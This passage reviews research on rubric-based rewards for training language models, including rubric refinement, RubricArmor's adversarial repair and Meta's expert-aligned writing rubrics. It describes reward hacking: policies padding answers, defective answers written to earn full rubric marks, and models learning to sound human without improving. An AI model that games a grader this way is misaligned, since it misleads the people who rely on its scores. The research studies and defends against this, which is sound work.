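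The researchers give a mathematical reason to expect that adding criteria to the rubric helps. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. The argument assumes that each added criterion belongs to the true reward. A criterion that o3-mini gets wrong would add error.

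They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general requests with rubrics written by people, and tried several ways of adding to them. The scores are win rates:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
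| The same, plus criteria from comparing with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus criteria from comparing with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing pairs of answers worked better than examining them one at a time, presumably because it is easier to notice a difference between two answers than something missing from one. Human-written rubrics appeared to add 16 points on AlpacaEval, but adjusting for response length removed the entire gain. The adjustment also reduced the further gain from comparing pairs, from about 8 points to between 2.4 and 3.5. Some of the new criteria penalised padding, for example by asking the response to avoid "over-enumeration", and these may explain part of the gain that remained.

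Later work has had mixed results. Updated rubrics did better than older ones in the DynamicRubric experiments, but Ye and Benton found that revising rubrics during training helped little with stories.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As a policy improves, more of its answers meet every criterion, and the rubric can no longer rank them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the best answers do by far the most harm. Their argument starts from a standard result about training that raises a reward while keeping the policy close to the original model. The ideal outcome is

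new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where a smaller β lets training change the policy more. The exponential makes high-scoring answers far more common and nearly eliminates low-scoring ones.

Suppose the original model's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, so their average is 0.5, and β is 0.1. If the scores match the true quality, training raises the average to 0.90. If the scores rank the worst half of the answers in reverse order, the average still rises to 0.90, because the trained model almost never writes those answers. But if the scores reverse the best half, the average reaches only 0.60. Training harder, with a smaller β, would then lower it toward 0.5, the original average.

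Real rubrics are more likely to give excellent answers the same score than to rank them backwards. Ties mostly stall training rather than misdirect it, so the calculation probably overstates the danger. But it does explain why an evaluator can seem accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor guide late in training.

Zhang and colleagues therefore refine each rubric with answers from stronger models. They score the answers with the current rubric, then have GPT-4.1 identify what distinguishes the top two and add or sharpen criteria to match. They then repeat the process. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

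The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the resulting rubrics. For health questions, they compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model. They also measured how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 preferred the same answer in pairs of strong ones:

| Rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
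| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% |
| The same, with answers from a wider range of models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% |

Better examples produced better rubrics and better policies. Imitating the excellent answers directly gave a win rate of 25.8%, so turning them into rubrics also helped. In longer runs, the policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse. Those trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

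As the last column shows, even the best rubrics gave GPT-4.1's preferred answer the higher score less than half the time. Ties counted as errors, so this isn't worse than guessing, but the rubrics still often failed to separate strong answers. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The researchers used the same model for both to rule out differences in taste between the rubric's author and the final judge, so the win rates show how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain of about five points is better evidence of general improvement.

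### Attacking the rubric before training

Comparing good answers may never reveal how a bad one could get full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, make this objection to both *Chasing the Tail* and online elicitation. Their method, RubricArmor, deliberately writes the bad answers first:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric but has a serious defect.
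2. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The verifier checks that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria.

This continues for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row produce no accepted revision.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is about the capital of France. The answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. The repaired rubric adds a factual check that catches this error, but a list of specific facts can't rule out every other false statement an answer might contain. The method is better suited to vague criteria, such as one that asks for a definition of convergence without stating what a correct definition must contain.

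Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine benchmarks of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad, so both parts of the attack matter. On one of the benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the repairs mostly replaced or sharpened criteria.

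The benefit for trained policies depended on the model. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor, compared with 18.2% with the unrepaired rubrics and 22.8% with *Chasing the Tail*. The stronger Qwen3-4B reached 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.7% with the unrepaired rubrics, a difference too small to mean much. Yang and colleagues cite the length-adjusted results as indirect evidence that the rubrics resist exploitation. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they did not track false credit during training, so the effect on reward hacking remains uncertain.

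RubricArmor also depends on its judge to recognise defects. If the judge wrongly considers a feature bad, the repaired rubric will penalise good answers that have it.

### When the judge prefers the wrong writing

All these repairs rely on some model to tell which answer is better. Researchers at Meta tested whether models can do this for academic writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports the experiments, which Meta published on its research blog that September. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Model judges saw both versions in both orders and preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged.

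The problem got worse when GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, with the model's section scoring higher than the expert's every time. These rubrics rewarded breadth and smooth phrasing and penalised experts for what they had deliberately left out, so a policy trained on them would learn to include everything.

Meta's paper *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents reinforcement learning with rubrics aligned with human experts as the remedy. The researchers start with pairs of expert and machine-written passages and revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages score higher. They then train a policy on the resulting rubrics and repeat the process with the improved policy's writing to find faults that the earlier rubrics missed.

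In a preliminary test with sections from eight papers, plus five others for checking, the experts' sections at first scored 4.2 points lower than the model's on the papers set aside for checking. After seven rounds of revision they scored 2.76 points higher. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. With expert writing set at 10, the results under the new rubrics were:

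| Kind of writing | Before training | After training | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

For paper sections, the trained model scored 9.6 on the least favourable of three rubrics. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem", meaning the large volume of polished but poor machine writing.

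The human evidence consists of 38 judgments. The researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's 16 times to 2. Readers preferred the trained model's stories 19 times to 1. These margins are too large to be chance, so they show that training improved the model. But neither group compared the trained model with the experts, so their judgments don't support the score of 9.6 out of 10.

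The method also relies on the expert's version being better. That is reasonable for published papers on average, though some introductions are bad. A larger risk is that the revised rubrics reward features that merely distinguish people's writing from a model's. A policy could then learn to sound human without making better choices about what to include. The researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may still favour their own model, and Novaknown notes that nobody outside Meta had tested the method at the time. A blind comparison of the trained model's sections with the originals, judged by readers who wrote neither, would address most of these doubts.

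Another experiment in the same paper suggests that experts need to give more than a general statement of what they want. Li and colleagues had an AI agent create benchmarks, writing both the tasks and the grading criteria, and used model judges to reject invalid ones. One benchmark tested whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the tasks the agent produced from a person's one-sentence instruction. Given a detailed specification and a selection of sources, the agent produced harder tasks that still passed the checks, and the score fell to 65.9. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the score fell less, from 90.7 to 84.4. Each benchmark had only ten tasks. The detailed version also supplied sources, so the experiment can't show whether the instructions or the sources helped more.
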